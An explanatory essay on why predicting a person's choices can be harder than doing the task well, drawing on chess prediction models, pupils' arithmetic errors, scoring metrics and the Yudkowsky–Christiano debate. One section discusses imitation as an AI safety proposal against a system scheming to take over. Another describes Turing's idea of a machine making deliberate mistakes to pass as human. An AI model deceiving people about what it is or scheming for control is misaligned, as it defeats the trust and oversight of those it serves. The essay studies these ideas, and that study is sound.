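# When predicting a person's choices is harder than doing the task well

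## Doing a task, matching a person's skill and predicting a person's choices

Doing a task well and predicting how a particular person will do it are separate problems, and a machine can be far better than people at the task while predicting them only roughly. For example, a calculator gives 408 for 17 × 24, but a certain pupil writes 288. Someone who knows how to multiply and knows that the pupil is weak at arithmetic still couldn't predict that answer without also knowing that the pupil drops carries.

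The pupil writes 24 above 17 and starts with 7 × 4 = 28, writing down the 8 but forgetting to carry the 2. Then 7 × 2 = 14 makes the first line 148 instead of 168. The second line, 240, is correct because it needs no carry, so the total is 388. With 17 on top, the pupil would have forgotten two carries and got 288. The order of the two numbers doesn't affect the correct product, but it changes the pupil's answer, so predicting that answer requires knowing which number the pupil put on top.

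Much of the evidence on this gap comes from chess, because online platforms record every move of huge numbers of games by players of all levels. By 2005, computers were clearly better than the best human players. Yet Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained to predict human moves (*Chessformer*, 2026), correctly predicts the move played only 57.1% of the time.

### Three kinds of success

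*Task performance* is how well a system does the task, judged by results such as games won or questions answered correctly. *Skill matching* means reaching the same overall level as a person, without necessarily making the same choices. *Choice prediction* means naming the option a person will choose in each case, or giving a probability for each option.

A machine can match a person's skill and still predict their choices poorly. Suppose a pupil takes a ten-question test and gets the first three questions wrong and the rest right, while a machine gets the last three wrong and the rest right. Both score seven out of ten, but their answers agree on only four questions.

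In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) made the same distinction in chess. Ordinary chess programs are designed to find the move that should be played. The project instead tried to predict the move a human would play, and then, more specifically, the move a human at a given skill level would play. They insisted on case-by-case agreement because a person and a machine with similar accuracy might still make very different decisions in individual cases.

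### What success at one leaves open

Being good at arithmetic does little to help someone work out how another person does it. While designing a computer tutor, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) concluded in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* that working out what is wrong with a pupil's method is much harder than doing the sum. One pupil never cleared the carry, so it accumulated from column to column, as it might for a child who counts carries on the fingers and forgets to fold them back. Another pupil wrote down the carried digit and left out the units digit. The teacher thought this pupil's answers were random for a good part of the school year, and the researchers thought so too at first. The rule they found was simple, but the pupil did not always follow it. He got 17 + 8 right, possibly by counting up on his fingers.

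Language models show a similar gap. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) encodes 101 documented misconceptions as small programs and uses them to generate the work of imaginary pupils. Each model was given one wrong answer and had to predict the same pupil's answer to another problem. For example, a pupil who evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13 evidently believes that the root of a sum is the sum of the roots. Asked for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 north, that pupil should answer 11, although the right answer is about 8.5. On average, nine open models solved 65.7% of the problems, but predicted the pupil's next answer only 40.5% of the time when the form of the problem changed in this way.

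The task is hard partly because one wrong answer may fit several faulty rules. But the models did even worse, at 32.3%, when the researchers described the misconception in words and asked for the answer it would produce, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues suspect that training models to be correct and helpful interferes with their ability to follow a wrong procedure faithfully. The "pupils" were programs, which made them easier to predict than children in one respect, because a program applies its rules consistently. But the models tested had at most 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the size of the gap could be quite different for the strongest systems.

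Predicting a person's answer can sometimes be easier than solving the problem. When the new problem had the same form as the old one, four of the nine models predicted the person's wrong answer more often than they solved problems correctly. One predicted the wrong answer 77.1% of the time and solved 65.0% of problems correctly. Repeating a mistake on a near-identical problem can take less mathematics than solving it correctly.

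Matching people's skill also doesn't ensure that a model can predict their choices. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate classrooms of pupils at four proficiency levels answering 631 multiple-choice questions from a US national mathematics assessment. The share of simulated pupils who answered each question correctly had a correlation of up to 0.82 with the real share (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). The simulations therefore reflected which questions pupils find hard, although the correlation could be high even if simulated marks were too high overall. They were much worse at predicting which wrong answers pupils choose. Depending on the model, the most popular wrong answer was the same for simulated and real pupils on only about 31–47% of questions.

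Even the overall level of skill can be hard to match, and greater ability at the task can make it harder. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), language models told to behave like pupils scored almost perfectly on questions where real pupils averaged 68.7%. More capable models simulated the pupils less faithfully. Random guessing got only 37.8% right, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than the language models' was. Acquaye and colleagues similarly found that models weaker at mathematics tended to track the real classes better.

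The usual measure of chess skill is the Elo rating, a number computed from a player's results against rated opponents. A player's expected score in a game depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated d points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 0.76 for a lead of 200 points. Because the calculation uses wins, draws and losses but not the moves, two players can have identical ratings and entirely different styles.

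*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) treats playing at an opponent's level and behaving like a human as separate goals for its chess program, Allie. Across opponents from beginners to experts, Allie's strength differed from its opponent's by an average of 49 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player is expected to score about 57% of the points. Although this is a close match in skill, the first guess of Allie's underlying network matched the human's move only 55.7% of the time.

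A system that reproduces the exact probabilities of a person's choices in every situation, and acts on them, will match the person's skill, getting the same results on average. Less exact prediction doesn't guarantee a match in skill. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) found that a model of human play with no access to the clock was too weak when players had plenty of time and too strong when they were rushed, though its overall accuracy was within a percentage point of a version that could use the clock.

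### How to score a prediction

Suppose that on repeated attempts at 17 × 24 the pupil would write 388 in 70% of cases and 408 in the other 30%. The simplest score for a predictor is its top-choice accuracy, the share of cases in which the person takes the option the predictor ranks as most likely. In chess this is called move-matching accuracy. A predictor that always ranks 388 first is right 70% of the time, and no predictor can do better without information about which attempts will be correct.

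Accuracy ignores how confident the predictor was. Log loss takes confidence into account. For each case, one looks up the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened and takes minus its logarithm, and the log loss is the average over all cases. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.7 costs 0.36, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. Here are three predictors of the same pupil:

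| Chance given to 388 | Chance given to 408 | Top-choice accuracy | Log loss | KL divergence from pupil to predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% (ties broken at random) | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The predictor that is 99% sure of 388 has the same accuracy as the one with the correct odds, but more than twice the log loss. Its log loss is also higher than that of the predictor that gives each answer a 50% chance, because each 408 adds a large penalty. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), a study of predicting individual chess players, warns that focusing on top-choice accuracy can hide larger improvements in the predicted probabilities. It also notes that an amateur will not always choose the same move in the same position, which keeps the best possible accuracy far below 100%.

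The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If P is the pupil's distribution and Q the predictor's, the divergence from P to Q is the sum, over all possible answers x, of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the table it equals the log loss minus 0.61. Even a predictor with the correct odds has a log loss of 0.61, because the pupil answers irregularly, and the KL divergence is the additional loss from having the wrong odds.

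KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. It is 0.78 from the pupil to the 99% predictor, but 0.31 in the other direction. The difference can even be infinite. Suppose a predictor gives 388 a chance of 69%, 408 a chance of 30%, and an answer the pupil would never write the remaining 1%. The divergence from the pupil to this predictor is only 0.01, but the reverse is infinite because the predictor gives some probability to an answer that the pupil never writes. Log loss averages over what the pupil actually writes, so it corresponds to the pupil-to-predictor direction and is barely affected by a small probability on an answer that never occurs.

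### Training a machine by imitation

Imitation learning uses a predictor to choose actions. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers record the situations a person faced and the choices the person made, then train a model to give those choices as much probability as possible. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a theoretical analysis of the method, defines the training rule as finding the model with the lowest total log loss on the expert's recorded actions. Zhang and colleagues trained Allie's choice of moves in the same way, minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the human's next move.

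If ten records of the pupil's work on 17 × 24 show 388 seven times and 408 three times, a model that gives 388 a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.69 on them. At 90%, the log loss is 0.76. It is lowest at 70%, where it is 0.61, so training moves the model's probability toward 70%. The log loss is the same whether or not 408 is the correct answer. A system trained on task performance, by contrast, would learn to write 408 every time because it is correct.

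An *imitator* is a system that acts by choosing what it predicts a person would choose. Two imitators with equally good predictions can differ in skill, depending on how they choose an answer. One that draws at random from the predicted probabilities writes 388 about seven times in ten, as the pupil does, so it matches the pupil's skill. An imitator that always takes the most likely answer writes 388 every time and does worse than the pupil. For a pupil who drops the carry in only 30% of attempts, always taking the most likely answer would give a perfect score.

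### The copycat

The distinction matters for AI safety because some proposals would make a powerful system safe by having it imitate a person. In the simplest version, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in *Against mimicry* (Arbital, undated), a "copycat" predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. In *Of simulations and inductive definitions* (paulfchristiano, 2016), he imagined a human taking over each task with a probability of 1% and the AI handling the rest as the human would. A copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do," so it will not scheme to take over the world, for example, unless its user would do so in its place. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends the idea against six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. But a machine that only matches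 or exceeds its user's performance does not offer the same assurance, because it could still do things the user wouldn't. The plan's appeal therefore depends on how well a machine can predict people, and Christiano judged it seriously flawed because most realistic systems will be unable to copy a person exactly.

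## The argument that exact imitation is harder than superior performance

Copying a person exactly may take more ability than outperforming that person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a written exchange with Christiano in 2018, and Christiano agreed. One example was Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master of the board game Go. Yudkowsky thought it would be harder to build a program whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shuusaku's than one that could beat him. Go programs have beaten the best living professionals since 2017, so they could presumably beat Shuusaku too. A program that passed for Shuusaku would have to find the same good moves, choose openings as he did, and make the same kinds of mistakes.

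The other example was a pocket calculator. A person is much more intelligent than a calculator but couldn't imitate one without pencil and paper, because imitating it would take all of the calculator's abilities in addition to the person's own.

### From prediction to performance

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A perfect predictor of a person can perform at that person's level by acting out its predictions.
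2. A machine can perform at that level, or far above it, without being able to predict the person.
3. So exact prediction is at least as hard as equal performance, and often harder than better performance.

A perfect predictor, meaning one that gets every probability exactly right, can match the person's results by drawing its own choices from those probabilities. The only other things it needs are a source of random numbers and enough speed to answer in time.

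The ability to do a task well isn't enough to predict how a particular person will do it. A calculator can't predict the wrong answers of a pupil who forgets to carry. A strong Go program estimates which moves are most likely to win, but those estimates don't help much in predicting which inferior move a particular person would choose.

Computer scientists often treat one problem as at least as hard as another if a solution to the first can be turned into a solution to the second with little extra work. A method that exactly predicts a person's choices can be used to match that person's performance, so exact prediction is at least as hard as performing equally well.

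The claim about *better* performance doesn't follow from the premises. A perfect copy of Shuusaku would play only as well as Shuusaku and would lose to the best programs. So a machine could have either ability without the other, and the claim that imitation is "often harder" is about how much work each one takes. Engineers built superhuman Go and chess players first and still can't predict human moves exactly, which supports that claim. But this order is weak evidence, because they worked on winning for decades before many of them tried to predict people.

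### Turing's deliberate mistakes

The idea is much older than the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the "imitation game", now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing made the same point as the calculator example, 68 years earlier, when he remarked that a man pretending to be the machine would be "given away at once by slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic."

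A machine pretending to be a person could give itself away by being too accurate. Turing wrote that it would make mistakes on purpose. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721.

The mistake is believable because someone adding the two numbers by hand gets exactly 105621 if they forget to carry the 1 from the tens to the hundreds. Turing didn't explain the number, but he did write that a faulty machine would probably be exposed by an unsuitable choice of mistake. An answer of 905721 also has one wrong digit, but few people would make that error. To produce a believable mistake, the machine needs a model of how people add, in addition to the ability to add correctly.

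Turing also considered the objection that the game is unfair to machines, which might fail because they think very differently from people. He called it "a very strong one" and replied only that the objection wouldn't matter if a machine passed anyway.

French (1990) developed the complaint into a full argument in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, starting with a parable. The people of a Nordic island know of no flying animals except seagulls. Their philosophers can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and jet aircraft fail the test, as would bats and albatrosses. French concluded that the islanders were testing for the flight of Nordic seagulls, and that the Turing test likewise tests for human intelligence, not intelligence in general.

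French then described "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations and would expose even a very intelligent machine. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". They also have opinions about names they have never heard before: "Flugly" seems plausible for a child's teddy bear but not for a glamorous film star, and "Flugblogs" seems a terrible name for a breakfast cereal. The interrogator would ask a group of people dozens of such questions beforehand, then identify the human as the candidate whose answers were closer to the group's average ratings. French argued that these reactions come from a lifetime of experience, and that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could reproduce them.

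This last claim was too strong. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could answer such questions, and offered as evidence a simple program that counted how often words appeared together in 350 million web pages. French objected that the program failed even on simple questions because word counts miss how concepts are related. But language models have since learned far subtler associations from far more text. A machine can therefore get the information it needs about people from records, without living a human life. French was still right that a machine needs this information and can't get it from intelligence alone.

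### Guessing what a writer already knows

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) applied the argument to language models, which developers first train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in human-written text. He argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He was responding to people who had reasoned that a model trained on human writing could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it.

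The clearest example uses a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. The hash is quick to compute, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from it. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the sentence that produced it. The writer picked a sentence, computed its hash and put the hash first, which took no special ability. A model that reads the page from left to right gets the hash first, so it would have to break the hash function to predict the sentence. A list that gives the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes, is a similar case, because the primes are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product.

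Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a small experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They took a row of 32 random bits and applied a fixed rule four times to get a new row, each time setting every bit according to its old value and those of its two neighbours. They then deleted some bits from the original row and trained a language model to predict the new row from what was left.

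Making an example takes the same small effort however many bits are deleted. For the predictor, each missing bit doubles the number of possible original rows, so ten missing bits leave 1,024 of them. The model eventually reached the lowest possible log loss, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of missing bits. Finzi and colleagues found this growth consistent with the model trying every possible original row and eliminating those that conflict with the part of the new row already seen.

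Human writers hide information too. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that names the criminal near the end. To predict the name, a model must work out from the evidence who did it, whereas the writer may have chosen the murderer first and written the evidence to fit.

A model that predicts human text also has to predict the mistakes in it. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine an actress who knows someone well enough to predict which errors that person will make. She would make those errors when playing the person on stage, but she wouldn't be as error-prone herself. Similarly, an actress playing a pupil who forgets to carry digits would make the same mistake, though she might know the right answer.

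Writers also have more time than the model. They may spend hours or days on a passage, while a model in training has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky put at roughly 200 steps. This handicap comes from how developers train language models, and a predictor given as much time as the writer wouldn't have it.

Some of the difficulty comes from facts that the writer observed and the predictor can't see. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) describes doctors recording cases of a new disease that they don't understand. Predicting that a bat farmer with a cough will develop a fever takes some theory of the disease, but the doctor only had to read the thermometer. A machine in the doctor's place could read the thermometer too, and could then predict the note easily. The same is true of news reports and the results sections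 of scientific papers, which Yudkowsky also mentions. These cases show that predicting the internet is harder than writing it, but they are much weaker evidence that it is hard to predict a person whose situation the machine can see. The hash and the murder mystery are more relevant to that claim, because in those cases the predictor lacks information that is in the writer's head.

### Harder by what standard?

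Yudkowsky ended *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by saying that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit called this comparison a type error, a programmers' term for combining things of incompatible kinds. Kulveit argued that a task has no particular difficulty until someone says how well it must be done.

Human brains also make predictions, for example about signals from the retina, and predicting these signals perfectly would be as limitless a task as predicting the internet perfectly. Predicting them well enough to live as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting the next word almost perfectly. But if the standard for predicting words is what GPT-4 achieved in 2023, neither task is clearly harder, because humans and GPT-4 were each better at their own task than the other was. Kulveit added that a phone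 can remember a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't, which tells us very little about which is more capable overall.

Christiano made a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense it is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by playing at random, so that win rate is not impressive.

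Yudkowsky replied that the essay had made only the narrower claim that being human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. It was meant to rebut the idea that training on human text can't take a model beyond human ability. Kulveit accepted that conclusion but still thought the reasoning invalid. The argument continued for years. One later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accused Yudkowsky of making a bold claim and then defending a modest one. Another reader took the disputed sentence to mean that the task leaves room for improvement beyond what humans can do, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this.

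Kulveit's objection is good against the sentence as written. It doesn't defeat the argument from the two premises, because that argument requires the predictor to give exact probabilities and the performer to do as well as the person. The conclusion therefore covers only exact prediction. A predictor that is right about half the time could be much easier to build than a strong player.

### Naming a choice and drawing from the same distribution

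An imitator doesn't have to name the choice that a person will actually make. It only has to make each choice as often as the person would. Turing illustrated the difference with the differential analyser, a mechanical calculating machine whose answers were slightly inexact. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what the analyser would give for π, but it could imitate the analyser by picking an answer at random with suitable probabilities:

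| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 55% | 19% | 6% |

If these are also the analyser's own odds, the two machines will give the same answer only about 37% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). The best way to predict the analyser's answer is to always guess 3.14, which would be right 55% of the time. But a machine that always answered 3.14 would be a worse imitation, because an interrogator who asked several times would notice that its answer never changed. So even a perfect imitator can often give a different answer from the person it imitates.

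When there are only a few options, a machine that can draw from the right distribution can also be used to estimate the probabilities. If a program picked chess moves exactly as a certain player would, running it 1,000 times in the same position and counting the moves would give each move's probability to within about three percentage points.

Counting doesn't work for long texts because the same text almost never appears twice. For these texts, imitation can be far easier than prediction. Another comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explains how a program could produce flawless pairs of hashes and sentences. It would choose a sentence first, compute its hash, and then write the hash followed by the sentence. The program would pass any test of whether its pairs look real, but it couldn't predict the sentence that follows a hash someone else had written.

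Yudkowsky had this difference in mind when comparing language models with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce examples that a second network can't tell from real ones. He held that generating something realistic generally takes less intelligence than predicting a particular thing. Christiano disagreed about one version of the task, in which a machine is given the beginning of a text and must complete it in a way that looks human. He thought this was even harder than predicting the next word. The hash shows why this could be so. A predictor can spread its probability over many sentences, but a machine that has to complete the line must commit to one, and anyone can check whether it fits the hash.

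An imitator can therefore easily keep track of a secret it made up itself, but working out someone else's may be very hard. When it writes a whole murder mystery, it can choose the murderer at the start, as an author would, but if it takes over halfway through a person's manuscript, it has to work out which character that person had in mind.

Some choices are unpredictable because they are random. Yudkowsky imagined a person making up nonsense words, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a mind so powerful that it could give "mongo" a 20% chance before hearing it. Kulveit replied that such a mind would be beyond superintelligence, and that any mind with limited resources would have better uses for them. Kulveit argued that one can often predict a systematic error by running the process that produced it, but that predicting a random error is like predicting lottery numbers.

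Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, but the best possible forecast, 50% for each side, is easy to make. The line with the hash is unpredictable in two ways. Before any of it appears, each character of the hash might as well be random, so a predictor can do no better than to give every possible character an equal chance, which takes no skill. The sentence that follows is hard to predict, but the hash usually determines which sentence it must be, so a predictor with enough computing power could find it. A low accuracy score alone doesn't show whether the cause is randomness or the difficulty of the computation. If the cause is randomness, the score has reached a noise ceiling, and a better predictor wouldn't raise it.

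### When prediction is the easier problem

Kulveit's remark about systematic errors also suggests that predicting a person's choices need not take more work than the person puts into making them. A program that leaves out the carries when it multiplies, as the pupil does, predicts the pupil's answers with about the same amount of work. In some situations, prediction takes even less work.

When a chess player in check has only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict it with certainty, even someone who would lose badly if they took over the game. In other positions, many moves are legal but one is obviously best. Turing's specimen questions include a position with a king and rook against a lone king, in which the rook can checkmate at once. Almost any experienced player would make that move, so a program designed only to win predicts people very well in such positions.

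Someone who follows a known rule is also easy to predict, even at a task no one can do well. If a man always plays his children's birthdays in the lottery, his wife can predict his numbers but not the winning ones. Turing described human "computers", the clerks who did long calculations by hand, as following a book of rules that they had no authority to depart from. Anyone with the same book could work out what they would write, except for their mistakes.

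Prediction can also be easier than the task when the person is certain to fail. You can predict that a passer-by given one minute to factor a 600-digit number will give up, even if you can't factor it yourself. In another of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and is told, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." A machine can give that answer without being able to write a sonnet. Prediction is harder if the person attempts the problem, because the predictor has to say which of many possible ways they will fail. Even then, it can be easier than solving the problem, as it was for the language models that had just seen the same mistake on a nearly identical question.

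These cases are consistent with the argument that exact prediction is at least as hard as equal performance. A machine that correctly predicts that a passer-by will give up can match the passer-by's performance, because the passer-by achieves nothing. The cases do refute any claim that predicting people is *always* harder than outperforming them, but they cover only part of what anyone does. An exact imitator of a chess player would have to predict every move, not just the forced ones.

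### Data, computing power and accuracy

How hard it is to predict something depends first on what the predictor knows about it. Turing pointed out that a digital computer with a complete description of another such machine can work out everything it will do, given enough speed and memory. Without the description, prediction may be hopeless. Turing wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a new number, though a copy of the program would have made the prediction trivial.

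Nobody has a complete description of a person, so an imitator has to learn from records of what the person did. The Go player Shuusaku died in 1862, so an imitator can't get any more of his games. A program that only has to beat him doesn't need his games, because it can play against itself and learn from the results. The claim that imitation is harder than superior performance is therefore strongest where a machine can practise the task without limit and has few records of the person. It is weaker where records are plentiful and success is hard to measure, as with writing a letter of condolence.

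Computing power matters because a predictor has to infer information it can't see. Finzi and colleagues note that with unlimited computation it could try every possibility, and the essential gap between producing data and predicting it would disappear. For real machines the gap may be enormous, as with the deleted bits, or quite small. In another experiment, the researchers generated sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol determined the odds of the next. The model was given only some of these odds, but it learned to estimate the rest from the sequence itself and reached the best possible log loss. A person's habits are like the missing odds because they show up repeatedly in what the person does, while a plan or secret that comes up only once is more like the deleted bits.

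The required accuracy varies just as widely. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. A machine could meet that standard while being wrong about most of what any particular person would say. French's interrogator, who has reaction times and ratings collected from a sample of people, would be much harder to fool. Yudkowsky's scholar, who has studied one player's games in detail, would be harder still.

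Predicting a person's choices exactly is at least as hard as performing as well as that person, whatever the data and computing power, because an exact predictor can always match the person's performance by making the choices it predicts. The claim that exact prediction is harder than *superior* performance applies to machines that have realistic computing power, know the person mainly from past behaviour, and must predict nearly exactly across a wide range of situations. Even then, the claim has exceptions. It is strongest for tasks like Go, where a machine can learn to win without studying any human player.

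## Noise, bounded rationality and individual habit

A prediction of someone's choice can fail for four reasons. The choice may be partly random, so the same person would sometimes choose differently in exactly the same situation. The person may make a systematic error that the predictor hasn't learned to expect, which is a mistake people regularly make in the same kind of situation. The person may have an idiosyncrasy, a stable habit that others of equal skill don't share. Or the choice may depend on something the predictor can't see, such as the person's mood, plans or remaining time.

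The pupil who works out 17 × 24 could show all four:

| Reason | Example | What would improve the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | The pupil remembers the carry on some attempts and forgets it on others, with no cause that anyone could find | Nothing beyond learning the right odds |
| Systematic error | The pupil drops carries, as many beginners do | Records of how beginners multiply |
| Idiosyncrasy | The pupil always writes the larger number on top | Records of this pupil's work |
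| Unseen input | The pupil drops more carries when the lesson is about to end | Knowing the time |

These reasons can be hard to tell apart. If a predictor can't see the clock, the clock's effect on choices looks random. So does a personal habit if the predictor doesn't know who is choosing. Suppose one chess player always opens with the king's pawn and another always opens with the queen's pawn. Each player's first move is perfectly predictable, but someone who doesn't know which one is playing can only give each move a 50% chance. "Noise" therefore usually means variation that can't be predicted from certain inputs, whether or not it has a cause.

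### How much of the error a better model can remove

Log loss divides exactly into a part that a better model could remove and a part that it couldn't. Let P(x) be the probability that a person chooses option x, and Q(x) the probability that a model gives to x. The expected log loss is the left-hand side of this equation:

−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The two sides are equal because log Q(x) is log P(x) minus log(P(x) / Q(x)). The first sum on the right is the entropy of the choice, which measures how unpredictable the person is. It is zero if the person always chooses the same option and highest if every option is equally likely. Q doesn't appear in it, so changing the model can't reduce it. The second sum is the KL divergence from the person to the model. A better model can reduce it, at best to zero.

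For the pupil who writes 388 in 70% of attempts and 408 in the rest, the entropy is 0.61, but this value depends on the predictor's inputs. Suppose that half of the attempts are rushed, and that the pupil writes 388 in 95% of the rushed attempts and 45% of the others, which is still 70% overall. A predictor that knows which attempts are rushed can guess 388 for those and 408 for the others, which raises its accuracy from 70% to 75%. Its lowest possible log loss falls from 0.61 to 0.44. Extra information can never raise this minimum, because a predictor can always ignore the information.

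Truly random variation in people's choices is hard to establish, because a model that is too simple makes people look more random than they are. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Random Exploration is Random*, using data from 1,392 people who had played a game with two slot machines. In each round, players were told which machine to use for the first four plays, then had either one free choice or six. With six choices, trying the machine that looks worse can be worthwhile, because players can use what they learn in later choices. People experiment more in these longer rounds, and their first free choice is harder to predict.

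The standard model of this game has only three adjustable numbers and represents the extra variation as noise. If that variation followed some complicated pattern, flexible neural networks should have found it, and the longer rounds should have become about as predictable as the short ones. The networks predicted better overall than the standard model, with a log loss as low as 0.43 compared with 0.54, but the longer rounds were still harder to predict. Without the player's identity, the networks predicted 81.1% of first free choices in short rounds and 73.1% in longer ones. Including it raised these figures to 81.9% and 75.9%. Adding information from the player's earlier rounds didn't close the gap either.

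The paper's title claims more than this evidence can support. The networks had no information about where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting, or how bored they were. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such influences would look like noise even if they completely determined the choice. The experiment does show that the standard model's simplicity isn't the whole explanation. An imitator that learned only from records of choices and rewards would probably face much the same limit.

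### The softmax choice rule

People also make mistakes because they can't consider everything. Bounded rationality means choosing as well as limited time, attention, memory and knowledge allow. The most common mathematical model of it is the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely. If option a has value V(a), the probability of choosing it is:

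P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

The sum covers all the available options b. The number β measures how sensitive the person is to differences in value. When β is zero, the person chooses completely at random, and as β grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose a chess player has three moves, which would win 60%, 55% and 30% of the time. With a sensitivity of 10, the three exponentials are e^6, e^5.5 and e^3, or about 403, 245 and 20. Dividing each by their total of 668 gives 60%, 37% and 3%. The table compares this player with a less sensitive one and a more sensitive one:

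| Sensitivity | Best move | Second-best move | Worst move | Highest possible accuracy | Lowest possible log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 60% | 37% | 3% | 60% | 0.78 |
| 30 | 82% | 18% | 0.01% | 82% | 0.48 |

A perfect model of the player with a sensitivity of 10 predicts the player's choices correctly only 60% of the time. Its log loss is 0.78 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), all of which is due to the entropy of the player's choices.

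A chess engine that always predicts the best move is right 60% of the time, as often as a perfect model of the player, though it has no information about them. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish the two, but log loss can. If the engine gave its top move a probability of 98% and the other two 1% each, its log loss would be 1.84, which is 1.06 higher than the perfect model's. This difference is the KL divergence, and a better model of the player could remove all of it.

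### When a player overlooks the best move

Now suppose the best move is a quiet retreat that the player never thinks of. Under the same rule, the player chooses the second-best move 92% of the time and the worst 8% of the time. The engine still picks the retreat, so its accuracy in predicting the player's move falls from 60% to zero.

The softmax model fails too. It still ranks the retreat first, and its log loss rises to about 1.2. Yet the player has become easier to predict, because the entropy of the choice has fallen from 0.78 to 0.27. The remaining 0.93 of the loss is model error. Changing the sensitivity doesn't help much, because softmax with any positive sensitivity gives a better move a higher probability than a worse one. It can give the second-best move a probability of at most 39%, but this player chooses that move 92% of the time.

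Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the softmax rule bases an action's probability on its true value and ignores how hard that value is to work out. They give the example of a traveller in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find. In a second maze, the route to the orange star isn't any longer but is harder to find, and the traveller settles for the blue star. The softmax rule can't account for the change, because the values are the same in both mazes. Methods that use softmax to infer people's goals from their choices have the same weakness, so they can mistake an oversight for a preference.

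### Limited search

People overlook good moves partly because they can't look far enough ahead. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of turns. With 30 options at each of four turns, there are 810,000. People therefore stop searching after a few steps or ignore branches that look unpromising. A player who looks two moves ahead will miss a sacrifice that pays off on the fifth, and will miss it whenever a similar position comes up. A predictor with the same limited search could anticipate this systematic error. The earliest attempts to predict chess players of a given strength used engines with limited search depth.

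Searching deeper can make a model play better but predict people's choices less accurately. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play unfamiliar board games against each other. Most of the games were variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards or rules, and no one played the same game twice. One model searched a single step ahead, scored each move by how much it advanced the player's own line or blocked the opponent's, and then applied the softmax rule. Another searched about five steps ahead and evaluated positions in a more sophisticated way.

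Over 9,892 moves, the simpler model's log loss averaged 0.51 per move lower than the deeper model's. The deeper model was only 0.17 better than one that chose moves at random. The result applies to beginners, and even for them the advantage of shallow search shrank late in the game, when there were fewer moves to consider.

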